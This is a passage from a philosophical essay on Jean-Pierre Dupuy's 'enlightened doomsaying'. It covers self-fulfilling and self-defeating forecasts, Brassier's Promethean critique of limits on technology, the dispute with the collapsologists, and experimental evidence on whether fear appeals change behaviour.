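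Near misses cannot frighten leaders who never hear of them. Petrov's decision became widely known only in the 1990s, too late to make anyone more careful during the Cold War, but the whole world followed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. According to the cryptographer Martin Hellman, Kennedy later put the odds of war at somewhere between one in three and even. Hellman compares the record of nuclear peace to sixty-six coin tosses that all came up tails. If every toss had landed flat immediately, the coin would probably be weighted towards peace, but the Cuban crisis was like a toss that teetered on its edge before falling, which suggests that luck played a part.

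Hellman uses near misses in the ordinary way, as evidence of how large the risk is. Dupuy instead writes that luck may one day "grow tired" of the coin always landing the same way. But earlier tosses of a coin don't affect later ones, and a long run of peace does not by itself make war more likely next year.

Ward Wilson, who led a project on rethinking nuclear weapons, denied that there was any paradox for Dupuy to solve. In a letter to Inference (2018), he wrote that deterrence works reasonably well, but that this is not good enough when a single failure would be catastrophic. It can fail because people make the threats, judge them and decide how to respond, and people make mistakes. Dupuy replied that Wilson recognised only the rationality of cost-benefit analysis, whereas deterrence made sense within a different theory of time, based on fate and accident. This does not answer Wilson,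 because both men think that deterrence may fail and Wilson can explain why without fate. They are close on the practical question, since both want to get rid of the weapons.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

The hydrologist has an easier way out than ε, which is to announce a probability. Dupuy and Grinbaum observe that what people decide depends partly on how they see the future and how uncertain they think it is. A *response function* describes this dependence by giving the actual probability of a catastrophe for each probability that somebody announces. Suppose that in the river town, announcing a flood with probability p makes the actual probability

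0.5 / (1 + 20p).

The more alarming the forecast, the more work the residents do on the dyke.

| Announced risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 2.4% |

The hydrologist finds a true forecast by setting the announced risk equal to the actual one. This gives 20p² + p − 0.5 = 0, whose only positive solution is about 0.135. If she announces 13.5 per cent, the residents do just enough work to reduce the risk from 50 per cent to 13.5 per cent. Her forecast is then correct, and nobody in the town has to think that the flood is fated.

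The remaining 13.5 per cent corresponds to Dupuy's ε, since it is the chance that prevention fails, and people act because that chance exists. But it is an ordinary probability and by no means very weak. Its size depends on how much the residents do in response to a given number.

Economists proved in 1954 that a public forecast can come true even when people react to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election predictions, were answering the worry that such reactions would make every public prediction in the social sciences false. Simon's example was a poll. Suppose a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but publishing that figure would move some voters to her opponent out of sympathy. A pollster who knows how voters react can publish a lower figure, perhaps 57 per cent,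 and their reaction will make it correct.

The proof is simple when the forecast is a single number. If the hydrologist announces a risk of 0 per cent, the actual risk cannot be lower, and if she announces 100 per cent, it cannot be higher. If the actual risk changes without sudden jumps as the announced risk rises, the two must be equal at some point in that range. There is exactly one such point when more alarming forecasts always lead to more precautions. There may be several when forecasts are self-fulfilling, as with the rumour about petrol.

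The theorem does not give the hydrologist a way to find the right number. Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that a forecaster could already predict events correctly in private and knew how people would react to a public announcement. A forecaster without this knowledge could try to learn it by trial and error. Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied this method in *Performative Prediction* (2020) for machine-learning models that change what they predict. A bank may charge borrowers more because its model predicts that they will default, and the higher payments may then cause more of them to default. The bank can keep retraining its model on the latest results. Perdomo and colleagues proved that under certain conditions this leads to a stable model, which fits the behaviour it produces. The main condition is that behaviour must not change too sharply when the model changes.

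The river town does not meet this condition, because its residents react sharply to small changes in a low forecast. Trial and error still works there, because near 13.5 per cent a small change in the forecast changes the risk by less. Suppose the hydrologist first announces 50 per cent, the risk without any warning, and then each year announces the risk that the previous forecast produced. Her forecasts are roughly 50, 4.5, 26, 8, 19, 10 and 16 per cent, and they eventually settle near 13.5. She could estimate each year's risk from many similar towns. But people who fear a catastrophe that can happen only once have no earlier rounds to learn from. They would have to work out the response function from other evidence, and a small mistake about how people react could make the forecast badly wrong.

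### When no forecast is true

The method fails if the response function jumps. Suppose the town council pays for the dyke only if the announced risk is at least 30 per cent, and the work cuts the risk from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. Any forecast below 30 per cent leaves the actual risk at 50 per cent, and any forecast of 30 per cent or more reduces it to 1 per cent, so no forecast is true. A hydrologist who corrected her forecast each year would alternate between 50 and 1 per cent forever, much as Dick's clairvoyants alternate between murder and restraint.

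Dupuy's ε, the chance that prevention fails, does not help her. Here it is 1 per cent, but if she announces 1 per cent, the council does nothing and the risk is 50 per cent. A true forecast could persuade this council to act only if the dyke left a risk of at least 30 per cent. More generally, ε must be at least as large as the smallest risk on which people will act, so it must be larger for people who are harder to alarm.

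Dupuy claims that a true forecast exists when ε is above zero and disappears when it reaches zero. This is exactly right for one kind of public, residents who do everything they can if there is any risk, however small, and nothing if there is none. If the work on the dyke still leaves a 1 per cent risk, the hydrologist can truthfully announce 1 per cent and the residents will act. If the work removes the risk completely, she has nothing true to announce. If she tells them the risk is zero, they do nothing and it is 50 per cent, and if she gives any higher figure, they act and it is zero.

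So ε does solve the paradox when belief is all or nothing and the slightest risk is enough to trigger it. But people like this would hardly need a doomsayer. Dupuy began with people who know that a disaster is likely and still don't believe in it, and they are more like the council. He could reply that his method lowers the risk at which they act, because it teaches them to see even an unlikely catastrophe as part of the actual future. But that is a psychological claim, and the logic of fixed points doesn't support it.

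Sudden jumps are also less likely when many people decide separately, because they do not all become alarmed at the same level of risk. Suppose the residents' thresholds are spread evenly between 10 and 50 per cent, and the risk falls from 50 towards 1 per cent in proportion to how many of them work on the dyke. A forecast of 28 per cent is then true, and about 45 per cent of the residents help. The problem is most serious when a few people decide for everyone, as a council or a president does. Even then, a forecast of 30 per cent could be true if the council were undecided at exactly that level and had about a 41 per cent chance of paying for the work, much as the man in Damascus settles on even odds. But no forecaster could count on the council being undecided in just this way.

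### Accurate or protective

Even when a true forecast exists, a false one may save more people. If the hydrologist announces that the flood is certain, the residents cut the risk to about 2.4 per cent, compared with 13.5 per cent after an honest forecast. Across a hundred such towns, exaggerating would prevent about eleven more floods.

The conflict is sharper with the council. The forecast with the smallest error is just under 30 per cent. It is about 20 points too low, because the council doesn't build the dyke and the town's risk stays at 50 per cent. A forecast of 30 per cent is 29 points too high, but it leads the council to build the dyke.

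Judging forecasters by their results does not remove the temptation to exaggerate. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a flood and 0 for none, so lower scores are better. In the town with the smooth response, the honest forecast of 13.5 per cent gives an average score of about 0.117. A forecast of 21 per cent gives about 0.100, although the actual risk is then less than 10 per cent. The hydrologist does better by exaggerating because her warning makes floods rarer, and rare floods are easier to predict. In *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found that scores designed to reward honesty do not generally do so when a forecast influences the event.

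Exaggeration has its own weakness because people can learn to correct for it. After enough springs in which floods follow only 2.4 per cent of her "certain" warnings, the residents may come to hear "certain" as "2.4 per cent". They then do as little as they would after an honest forecast of 2.4 per cent, and the actual risk rises to about 34 per cent, far higher than if she had told the truth from the beginning. If they keep adjusting their beliefs to what happens, they end up expecting a risk of 13.5 per cent whatever she announces. People can't learn this way when a catastrophe can happen only once, so the temptation to exaggerate is strongest there.

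Instead of giving a single number, the hydrologist can also honestly say that the risk is 50 per cent if the residents leave the dyke alone and 2.4 per cent if they work as hard as they would when certain of a flood. Both statements stay true whatever the residents do, and the residents can decide for themselves how much work the extra safety is worth.

Conditional warnings of this kind can still be wrong. In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow said nuclear war within ten years was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their weapons. Dupuy takes the story from Schelling's Nobel lecture, and complains only that Snow should have written "necessity" instead of "certainty". The powers built thousands more weapons over the next decade, and there was no nuclear war. Snow had been too sure of his prediction. It did not defeat itself, because nobody had heeded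 his warning in the way he asked.

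## Brassier's defence of technological ambition against Dupuy

Almost everyone agrees that a flood or a nuclear war would be a disaster, so Dupuy can go straight to how to prevent one. He has more to prove about technologies that would change human beings. On his Stanford page, he lists human genome editing among the looming disasters, as an example of runaway technology, yet many people would welcome it.

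The philosopher Ray Brassier takes the opposite side in *Prometheanism and its Critics*, an essay in *#ACCELERATE#* (2014), Mackay and Avanessian's anthology of radical writing about technology and capitalism. His main target is Dupuy's 2007 paper *Some Pitfalls in the Philosophical Foundations of Nanoethics*. Nanoethics deals with the moral questions raised by nanotechnology, or engineering on the scale of atoms and molecules. Dupuy was responding in part to a 2002 US National Science Foundation report that predicted that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science would converge and bring about a "transformation of civilization".

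### The given and the made

Dupuy complains that most writers on nanoethics confuse ethics with managing risk. He borrows an example from Kant, in which two shopkeepers deal honestly with customers, one out of duty and the other for fear of losing trade. Only the first acts morally, though they behave identically. A government that regulates nanotechnology to avoid scandals is like the second shopkeeper. It will also conclude that its greatest risk is falling behind other countries, and so will reject in advance any objection to the race.

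Dupuy thinks a broader weighing of costs and benefits would not help. Besides his earlier objections to risk calculation, he argues that these technologies may change the values people would use to judge them. An American presidential commission noted in 1982 that people who kept altering their own genes might come to think differently about what a person is. Similarly, if a drug abolished grief, people who had taken it might be glad, while we might think they had lost part of what it is to love someone. Dupuy says that such a change is good and bad at once, and that no research could tell us which verdict to use. This is a real difficulty, but it also counts against Dupuy, because he can't call the change a catastrophe if nobody can say whether a changed humanity would be better off.

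Dupuy finds another reason for caution in the work of Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher and Anders's first wife. Arendt distinguished human nature, a fixed essence that perhaps only a god could know, from the human condition, which is everything that shapes human lives. Some of it is given, such as birth, death and the Earth, and people make the rest, such as a railway that determines where a town grows up. Dupuy says that people can remake much of what shapes them while respecting "the fragile equilibrium between the given and the made". He fears that the new technologies express a revolt against everything given. In 1956, Anders had called a similar feeling "Promethean shame", the embarrassment of having been born instead of made.

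Dupuy also sees a paradox in the project. To redesign themselves, people must regard themselves as mechanisms, and he thinks they then lose sight of any purpose the redesign could serve. This does not follow. Someone who takes pills for depression treats her brain as a mechanism because she wants to get back to her work and her friends.

Dupuy's most emotional argument concerns suffering. He contrasts the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who described disease and death at any age as "problems to be overcome", with the Catholic thinker Ivan Illich, who urged people to accept that they would never eliminate pain and would certainly die. According to Dupuy, traditional cultures helped people bear pain and death by giving them a meaning, largely through the sacred, which set limits to human life. He argues that science removed those limits, and with them the ability to make sense of suffering: "One cannot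 make sense of what one seeks only to extirpate." But the parents of a child with leukaemia may want only to destroy the disease, and looking after her may still be the most meaningful thing they ever do.

### No limit fixed in advance

Brassier uses *Prometheanism* to mean the view that we have no reason to assume a predetermined limit to what we can achieve or to how we can transform ourselves and our world. The name comes from Prometheus, who in Greek myth stole fire from the gods and gave it to human beings. Brassier shares the National Science Foundation's interest in re-engineering human beings but rejects the politics of its admirers, who champion capitalism. He finds his own version of Prometheanism in Marx. *Accelerationism* (2022), a chapter from a book on modern myths of technology and nature, places him among the left-accelerationists, who hope to get beyond capitalism by putting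 its technology under democratic control.

His argument against Dupuy runs roughly as follows:

1. We have no reason to assume that a limit to human achievement or self-transformation is fixed in advance.
2. Dupuy says that people should respect a balance between the given and the made, so he has to show where the balance lies.
3. Illich's answer is that birth, suffering and death are permanent features of human life. But medicine has already transformed all three, and people in different periods have disagreed about how much suffering is unavoidable.
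4. People do find meaning in suffering and death, but this does not show that life would be meaningless without them.
5. With no way to locate the balance, Dupuy is only assuming that the world has a proper order which people must accept. That is a theological premise, and nobody made the world.
6. Upsetting the balance is therefore not wrong in itself. Technology will sometimes have disturbing consequences that nobody intended, but these are no objection to the wish to foresee and control.

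Brassier is most convincing on suffering. Before surgeons began using ether in the 1840s, patients who needed an amputation usually had to endure it awake. Some no doubt found meaning in bearing the pain bravely, but hardly anyone would now refuse the anaesthetic to regain that meaning. Dupuy needs to explain why ageing or death is different. It is not enough to say that people have always faced them, because before anaesthetics people had always faced the pain of surgery too.

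The charge of hidden theology is weaker. A balance can matter even if no one ordained it. A fishing village that catches no more cod each year than the stock can replace is respecting a balance, and the villagers can do so without believing that God set the limit. But Dupuy never identifies anything like the cod stock, which would show what goes wrong when people upset the balance between the given and the made.

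Dupuy also denies in the paper that the problem is breaking a taboo guaranteed by nature or the sacred. He mocks the idea that Judaism and Christianity forbid "playing God", because the Bible presents humans as co-creators of the world. Religion can also support the Promethean side. In another essay in the anthology, Benedict Singleton describes Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Moscow librarian and devout if unorthodox Christian. Fedorov wanted humanity to abolish death, resurrect everyone who had ever lived and steer the Earth through space like a ship.

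Brassier knows that Dupuy allows for human creativity, but he finds the theology at a deeper level, in a Talmudic story that Dupuy retells. The prophet Jeremiah makes an artificial man, a golem, who can speak. The golem tells Jeremiah that making him has brought confusion into the world and that the remedy is to unmake him. Jeremiah does so and concludes that people should learn how to create a man but not do it. Brassier objects that we never learn why disturbing the order of creation is destructive. In Dupuy's telling, however, the golem explains that people who meet a stranger in the street will no longer know whether God or Jeremiah made him. This matters only to someone who thinks that being made by God gives a person a special standing, so Brassier's charge fits the story better than the rest of the paper.

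The two philosophers are closer on self-imposed limits. Dupuy proposes that a free society needs a principle of self-limitation, and he appeals to Rousseau and Kant, who defined freedom as obeying a law that one gives oneself. Brassier also follows Kant and defines rationality as the ability to make rules and be bound by them, but he adds that the rules change over time. On that account, a country that bans the editing of human embryos is exercising its reason, provided that it can explain the ban and is willing to reconsider it. Brassier can object only if the country treats the ban as beyond question.

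Brassier's point about disasters is true but limited. When a bridge collapses, engineers learn to calculate loads better rather than giving up on calculating them. But the collapse may still be a good reason not to build another bridge of the same design. The reasoning also assumes that someone survives to learn from the mistake, and no one would after human extinction. Anyone who wants to foresee and control events has to get the largest dangers right the first time, which is the problem Dupuy's method addresses.

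### Who pays for progress

Brassier says that we should be very wary of anyone who tells us that our suffering means something. He quotes the novelist J. G. Ballard's remark that "all progress is savage and violent", and answers that savage progress may still be progress. In *On Ray Brassier and Prometheanism*, a response to a talk Brassier gave on the subject in New York in 2013, Gyrus asks why suffering for the sake of progress should be easier to justify than suffering for the sake of meaning.

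A partial answer is that people can check whether progress has occurred. Vaccination campaigns ended smallpox, and anyone can compare the lives saved with the harm the vaccine did. No similar comparison is possible for the meaning that smallpox gave to its victims' lives. Brassier also insists that some savageries are better than others and that we must learn to tell them apart. But he offers no test for doing so and does not say where acceptable savagery ends, even though he faults Dupuy for not saying where the balance between the given and the made lies.

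A fair test would have to consider who suffers and who gains. A patient who accepts a painful operation in order to walk again differs from a miner who breathes toxic dust so that people in another country can drive cleaner cars. In *Brometheanism*, Galloway makes this complaint about accelerationists in general, without naming Brassier. He argues that those who accelerate do so by exploiting other people, and that young white male academics in England are not the ones who suffer most. He also points out that if Prometheanism just means overcoming natural limits with technology, the hydrogen bomb and the contraceptive pill are equally Promethean, and somebody still has to decide how to use them.

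Galloway finds a remedy in Plato's version of the myth. Prometheus gives human beings fire and technical skill, but they go on fighting one another, so Zeus sends Hermes to give them respect and a sense of justice. Hermes distributes these equally to everyone, unlike the gift for music or medicine, which only some people have.

Brassier could accept all of this. He defends the ideals of equality and justice at the start of his essay, which he presents as an incomplete sketch of a longer project. But the omission is serious when the danger is a catastrophe. A laboratory that engineers a dangerous virus may win prizes if the work succeeds, but if the virus escapes, it endangers people on every continent who were never asked. Brassier's argument that disasters do not discredit the wish for control gives these people no reason to accept the risk.

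### From human limits to a fixed future

In his essay, Brassier attacks Dupuy's view of human limits. He never mentions doomsaying, prophecy or projected time (Dupuy's theory of a fixed future) in the main text. He also shows no particular commitment to the ordinary picture of time. He opens by asking whether we should try to do something "even to time", and he admires Ballard's stories for disrupting the usual order of past, present and future.

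Brassier's earlier book, *Nihil Unbound* (2007), uses an approach that resembles Dupuy's. Gyrus reports that Brassier treats the eventual extinction of everything in the universe as though it had already happened, and ends by telling the philosopher to recognise that "he or she is already dead". Noah tells the crowd the same thing, but he hopes they will prove him wrong, whereas nobody can do anything about the end of the universe.

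Dupuy himself connects the two subjects. He begins his paper on Noah by blaming the spirit of "Promethean humanism" for both the dynamism of the modern world and the danger it is in. The nanoethics paper also refers readers to Dupuy and Grinbaum for a better idea of prudence, which includes projected time. So it is reasonable to ask whether a fixed future plays the same role in Dupuy's method as God does in the theology Brassier rejects.

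There are some signs that Dupuy's doomsaying brings back the idea of the given. He calls the foretold deaths marks of "an implacable destiny", which sounds like something to which people must submit. He also quotes a saying that he attributes to Amerindian tradition, "The earth is loaned to us by our children", and concludes that we have received nature from the future. Our descendants thus replace God as the givers. But Dupuy adds that we are the ones who make those descendants. People would then be creating an authority and treating it as though it stood outside them, much as Rousseau wanted citizens to obey their own laws as they obey the laws of nature. This need not be religious. A smoker does something similar when she puts the decision out of her hands by giving a friend 500 euros to burn if she ever lights another cigarette.

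Dupuy might accept the comparison with the sacred. In an interview with the Czech magazine A2, he says that the economy took over the sacred's function of restraining violence by violent means, but that this does not make the economy sacred. A fixed future could likewise restrain people as a god once did without being a god. He is more guarded about the word "prophet", which his interviewer called a technical term for someone between an expert and a visionary. In his 2020 essay, Dupuy says that the prophet of doom's role is free of religious reference, "at least in appearance". His definition of the role is secular enough, since it requires only that the prophet allow for the effect of his own words, which Massé did with a set of production targets.

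Brassier could make the better objection that believers may not question the order of the world. Dupuy's prophet resembles an oracle in this respect, since nobody can refute him once he has added "barring an accident", but he would no longer resemble one if he gave epsilon a numerical value.

The method also assumes little about human beings. It assumes that people do not believe what they know about disasters. This is a psychological claim that may be false of some people, and a Promethean might hope to change the tendency through education or perhaps one day by altering the brain. The method also assumes that people want to avoid the future they are told about. Nearly everyone wants to avoid nuclear war. But suppose a prophet announces that by 2100 nobody will die of old age. Dupuy might see this as the loss of something precious, while Kurzweil would try to make it come true. Doomsaying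 cannot unite a public that disagrees about whether the announced future is bad. To use it against genome editing, Dupuy would first have to win the argument about human limits, so in that case Brassier's criticism does affect his method.

### A Promethean doomsayer

Enlightened doomsaying is a method for taking the future seriously, so it fits the name Prometheus, which means "forethought", as Galloway points out, but it fits the myth less well. According to a post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Prometheus is also said to have deprived human beings of knowledge of the future. In Aeschylus's play he is proud of having stopped them from foreseeing their doom and given them blind hope instead. A Promethean who took up enlightened doomsaying would have to give up some of that hope, because the method requires people to foresee a catastrophe.

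Prometheans already look back from imagined futures, though usually from pleasant ones. Singleton writes that Fedorov's movement "raced into the future and looked back", so that gravity and death came to seem like obstacles people could remove. Noah looks back from a future he wants to avoid. His sackcloth might also supply the feeling and desire that O'Sullivan, in *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis*, finds missing from Brassier's purely rational programme for remaking human beings. O'Sullivan looks for them in art and fiction.

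Modern audiences may respond to a prophecy of doom as Noah's carpenter did, by building something. Singleton describes environmentalists who read that Antarctic ice shelves are breaking up and begin to think that a settlement on another planet would be a sensible precaution. This would dismay Dupuy, who warns that people who believe the world's salvation depends on them may throw themselves into "a headlong rush toward the abyss". Yet his method does nothing to prevent it. A prophet who convinces the public that deadly heat is coming has not told them whether to burn less coal or to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. To choose, they would have to compare how well each is likely to work and what side effects it might have.

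A strict version of projected time would be harder for a Promethean to accept. If human beings never cure ageing, then in projected time they never could have cured it, so there is a limit to what they can achieve. Dupuy can reply that nobody knows this limit in advance, and that necessity appears only after the event, so no one could cite the limit as a reason to stop a research project. He also presents the theory as useful rather than true. A Promethean could therefore adopt it when thinking about nuclear war and drop it when planning research on ageing, but someone who can do that is only imagining a fixed future.

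## Whether foretelling catastrophe makes people act

Dupuy's method depends on his claim that people who see a disaster as fated will do more to prevent it than people who merely think it likely. That could be false even if his theory of time were flawless, because fatalism might make people give up. Gillouard (2020), in *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe*, answers this worry with the life of the French philosopher Simone Weil. In 1934 she compared modern society to a driverless car racing through rough country, which would sooner or later crash. She spent her remaining nine years working against oppression and planning a better civilisation, so certainty about collapse does not always lead to resignation. But Weil did not expect to prevent the crash. She worked for the people whom the system was already hurting and for those who would rebuild afterwards. Her life is also only one case, which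 is poor evidence of what most people would do.

### People who profit from the present course

Shores pointed out that oil and coal companies have no reason to coordinate around Dupuy's picture of the future. Some rich people may not fear the catastrophe, because they expect to escape it. In *Diabolical Diagramming*, Shores retells a story by the writer Douglas Rushkoff, whom five wealthy men asked to speak about the future of technology. One of them was building a bunker, and the group spent an hour discussing how to control their guards once money had lost its value. These men take the catastrophe as seriously as Dupuy wants people to, and their belief has made them act, but they are preparing to survive it instead of preventing it.

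Shores bases his own branching model of the future on the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's account of the painter Francis Bacon. Bacon would begin with a recognisable figure, throw paint at part of the canvas or scrub it with a rag, and then rework the rest around the accidental marks. In Shores's political version, which he calls "diabolical diagramming", weaker groups keep several possible futures in mind and disrupt the existing order at chosen points, hoping that the disruption will spread. He mentions a handbook by the protest movement Extinction Rebellion on how to block a road so that stranded travellers join the protest instead of resenting it.

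Shores answers the objection that this leaves the planet to chance by arguing that when catastrophe is already almost inevitable, making the outcome less certain can only reduce the risk. That is true only if the disruption doesn't turn people against the cause, and some of the delayed travellers will only be angry about being late for work. Shores also has no more evidence that an open future motivates people than Dupuy has that a fixed one does.

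The philosopher and psychoanalyst Pierre-Henri Castel, whom Gillouard discusses, makes the conflict of interests part of the prophecy. Castel asks his readers to suppose that less time separates them from the last human being than from Christopher Columbus. He imagines that the rich already know this and have decided to enjoy themselves while they can. Gillouard thinks this story gives people someone to be angry with, whereas Jonas and Dupuy write as though all of humanity were in the same position. But he fears that everyone else would be tempted to copy the rich if extinction were certain, so he would leave the ending open. He thinks a catastrophe moves people most when they see it as unavoidable and already under way but its final outcome as undecided, and even then only if they already accept a duty to protect its victims.

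Gillouard also argues that Dupuy's method suits sudden accidents better than gradual disasters. A nuclear war could start with one error, which people can try to postpone for ever. Global warming comes from billions of ordinary acts, such as driving to work, so there is no single accident to guard against. Dupuy partly concedes the point in *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement* (2022). He writes that people should perhaps fear a long decline more than one great catastrophe, because they can adjust to almost any misery. Such a decline has no "day after tomorrow" when someone like Noah could look back on the catastrophe.

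### Trusting to luck

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas raised another objection in Pelopidas (2008), *From incredulity to action*, an article in the French journal *Esprit*. According to Shores, Pelopidas objects that Dupuy never turns his ideas into a political programme, and that people who see how hard the method would be to apply may do nothing and hope for good luck. Dupuy agrees that enlightened doomsaying is "not a blueprint for political action". He could add that a warning doesn't have to explain how to prevent the disaster, but a warning is useful only if people can act on it and know how. Pelopidas also suspects that people can't properly fear a terrible disaster until they have lived through one, which is a problem for a method meant to prevent the first.

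In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility*, Pelopidas (2021) argues that scholarship on nuclear weapons has suffered from a "survivability bias" and has failed to account for luck, although political and military leaders have long acknowledged it. In a Columbia University (2022) podcast, he gave luck as one reason not to behave as if nuclear explosions were impossible.

Whether foretelling catastrophe makes people act depends on how they think about a narrow escape. Dupuy says he is still shaken because his daughter flew from Rio de Janeiro to Paris the day before an airliner on the same route disappeared into the Atlantic. He asks whether he would feel the same if she had flown a year earlier. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports experiments that support the distinction he has in mind. People who interpreted a near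 miss as a disaster that did not happen took greater risks, such as staying at home when a hurricane approached, while those who interpreted it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. This also supports Dupuy's advice to keep near misses in mind, but the participants did not have to think that any disaster was fated.

### The quarrel with the collapsologists

Dupuy accuses other prophets of discouraging people. Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens, the best-known collapsologists, published the bestseller *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* ("how everything can collapse") in 2015. They define collapse as a process that ends with most people unable to get basics such as water, food and housing at a reasonable cost through services regulated by law. They write that there is no real alternative to it, in a line quoted by the French journal Sesame (2021). Yves Cochet, a former environment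 minister, called the collapse of globalised society possible from 2020, probable in 2025 and certain around 2030.

Dupuy complains that collapsologists announce a fate that nobody can change and then stop there, "frozen in their powerlessness". Because their predictions don't take into account their own real influence on the public, they only add to the panic. He thinks complacent optimists discourage action just as much, although a disaster that followed from inaction would prove the optimists wrong and the collapsologists right. In *Contre l'effondrement*, Thoreau and Zitouni similarly argue that a catastrophe has meaning only if people can ward it off, and that a story with no way out leads to cynicism.

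Servigne and Stevens give an answer that sounds very like Dupuy's and follows the same reasoning as Noah's carpenter, who offered to build an ark. In a passage Gillouard quotes, they write that collapse is certain and for that reason not tragic, because admitting it makes it possible to avoid its catastrophic consequences.

Declerck and Macraigne (2025), in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, conclude that the dispute between Dupuy and the collapsologists is largely unfounded and comes from a misunderstanding on both sides. Dupuy accuses the collapsologists of closing off the future by treating collapse as a scientific certainty, though the catastrophe in his own account must also appear inevitable, apart from some indeterminacy. The collapsologists tell people that collapse is certain but that they can soften it, while Dupuy tells them that catastrophe is their fate but that they can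 put it off. The difference is clear enough in theory, but a listener could easily miss it. Showing that one message motivates people and the other paralyses them would require evidence about how listeners respond.

Neither side has offered much evidence. Gillouard suspects that people who expect an imminent collapse will prepare themselves and their neighbours for it and neglect those who are already suffering. He adds that some collapsologists hope for a fairer society afterwards, which gives their readers a reason to wait for the collapse. His argument is plausible, but he bases it on the collapsologists' writings and doesn't show how their readers behave.

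### Experiments on frightening messages

Psychologists have better evidence about the simpler question of whether frightening people changes their behaviour. They call a message designed to do this a fear appeal. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students talks about tooth decay. A net 36 per cent of students who heard the mildest talk moved towards the recommended habits, compared with 8 per cent of those who heard the most frightening one. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defences that Janis and Feshbach described: people avoid thinking about the subject, become hostile to the speaker, or play down the threat.

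Later theories tried to explain when fear leads to action. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes one of the most widely used, in which a frightened person may control the danger by doing what the message recommends, or control the fear by rejecting the message. She is more likely to control the danger if she thinks that the recommended step works and that she can take it. For example, a smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may ring a clinic if there is one nearby, or turn the packet over if there isn't. Fleming similarly suggested that people recognise a risk only as far as they think solutions exist.

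*Appealing to Fear* (Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. It compared the attitudes, intentions and behaviour of people who received a fear appeal with those of people who received a milder message or none. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, which puts the typical person in the fear-appeal group ahead of about 61 per cent of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message also told people that they could follow the advice and that it would work, and 0.21 when it did not. Fear appeals worked better for things people do once, such as having a vaccination, than for things they must keep doing. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired, so the 1953 result appears to be an exception.

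These figures are encouraging for doomsayers, but attitudes are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, reports that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people were vaccinated. In it, Ryoko Sato and Yoshito Takasaki showed women in rural Nigeria a flipchart about tetanus, with or without a fear appeal. Women who saw the frightening version thought tetanus was more serious, but they were no more likely to get vaccinated. The main obstacle was the cost of getting to the clinic. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of road-safety experiments, likewise found that threatening messages frightened drivers but did not, on average, change how they drove.

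Hopeful messages have no clear advantage either. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies with 21,656 participants, in which messages about the benefits of preventing disease persuaded people more than messages about the harm of failing to. But the difference was tiny, equivalent to a correlation of 0.03, and Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen, who carried out the meta-analysis, traced it mainly to studies of dental hygiene.

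The finding about remedies seems to conflict with an observation Dupuy made in 2022. A very alarming report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, left open the possibility of a technical solution. He says this was enough to make environmental concern disappear from that spring's French presidential campaign. The war in Ukraine and rising prices are likelier explanations, but he may still be right about some kinds of remedy. The messages that Tannenbaum and colleagues studied offered people something to do themselves, whereas the prospect of a machine that someone else may one day build to remove carbon from the air gives them a reason to wait.

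In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short interventions about climate change or to a control group. One intervention, which presented facts about climate change in a "doom and gloom" style, increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 per cent, more than any other. But participants could also plant real trees by working through a tedious task, and none of the interventions increased the number they planted. Several reduced it, perhaps because people had already spent time on the intervention.

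The exercise closest to Noah's performance was writing a letter to a member of a future generation. It makes people consider the present from a later date, as Dupuy recommends, and it increased support for climate policies more than anything else in the study, though only by 2.6 per cent. But the writers had to assume that someone would be alive to read the letter, so they were not picturing a doomed world.

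*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout. Hoes and Gilardi measured worry, so their results don't show whether anyone would act on it.

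In an earlier experiment, preventing a disaster did cost people money. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Manfred Milinski and colleagues, 2008) describes groups of six in which each member received 40 euros and could pay into a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund reached 120 euros, members kept whatever they had left. If it did not, they faced a known chance of losing everything.

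| Chance of losing everything if the group missed its target | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5 out of 10 |
| 50% | 1 out of 10 |
| 10% | 0 out of 10 |

Groups clearly did more when the danger was greater, but half the groups facing a 90 per cent risk still failed. At that risk, a player who paid her fair share of 20 euros in a successful group kept 20 euros for certain, while a player in a group where nobody paid could expect only 4. The experimenters had told the players the odds, so the players had no reason to doubt the danger. They failed because each hoped the others would pay, and a stronger belief in the disaster would not have removed the temptation to leave it to them.

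### How to test belief in fate

These experiments show some effects of fear, but none directly tests Dupuy's claim. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* explains that a typical fear appeal takes the form "if you do not do this, something terrible will happen". That conditional warning assumes the future is still open. The climate and AI messages described grave dangers, but they did not ask people to accept that the worst was bound to happen. The effect of presenting a catastrophe as fated therefore remains unknown.

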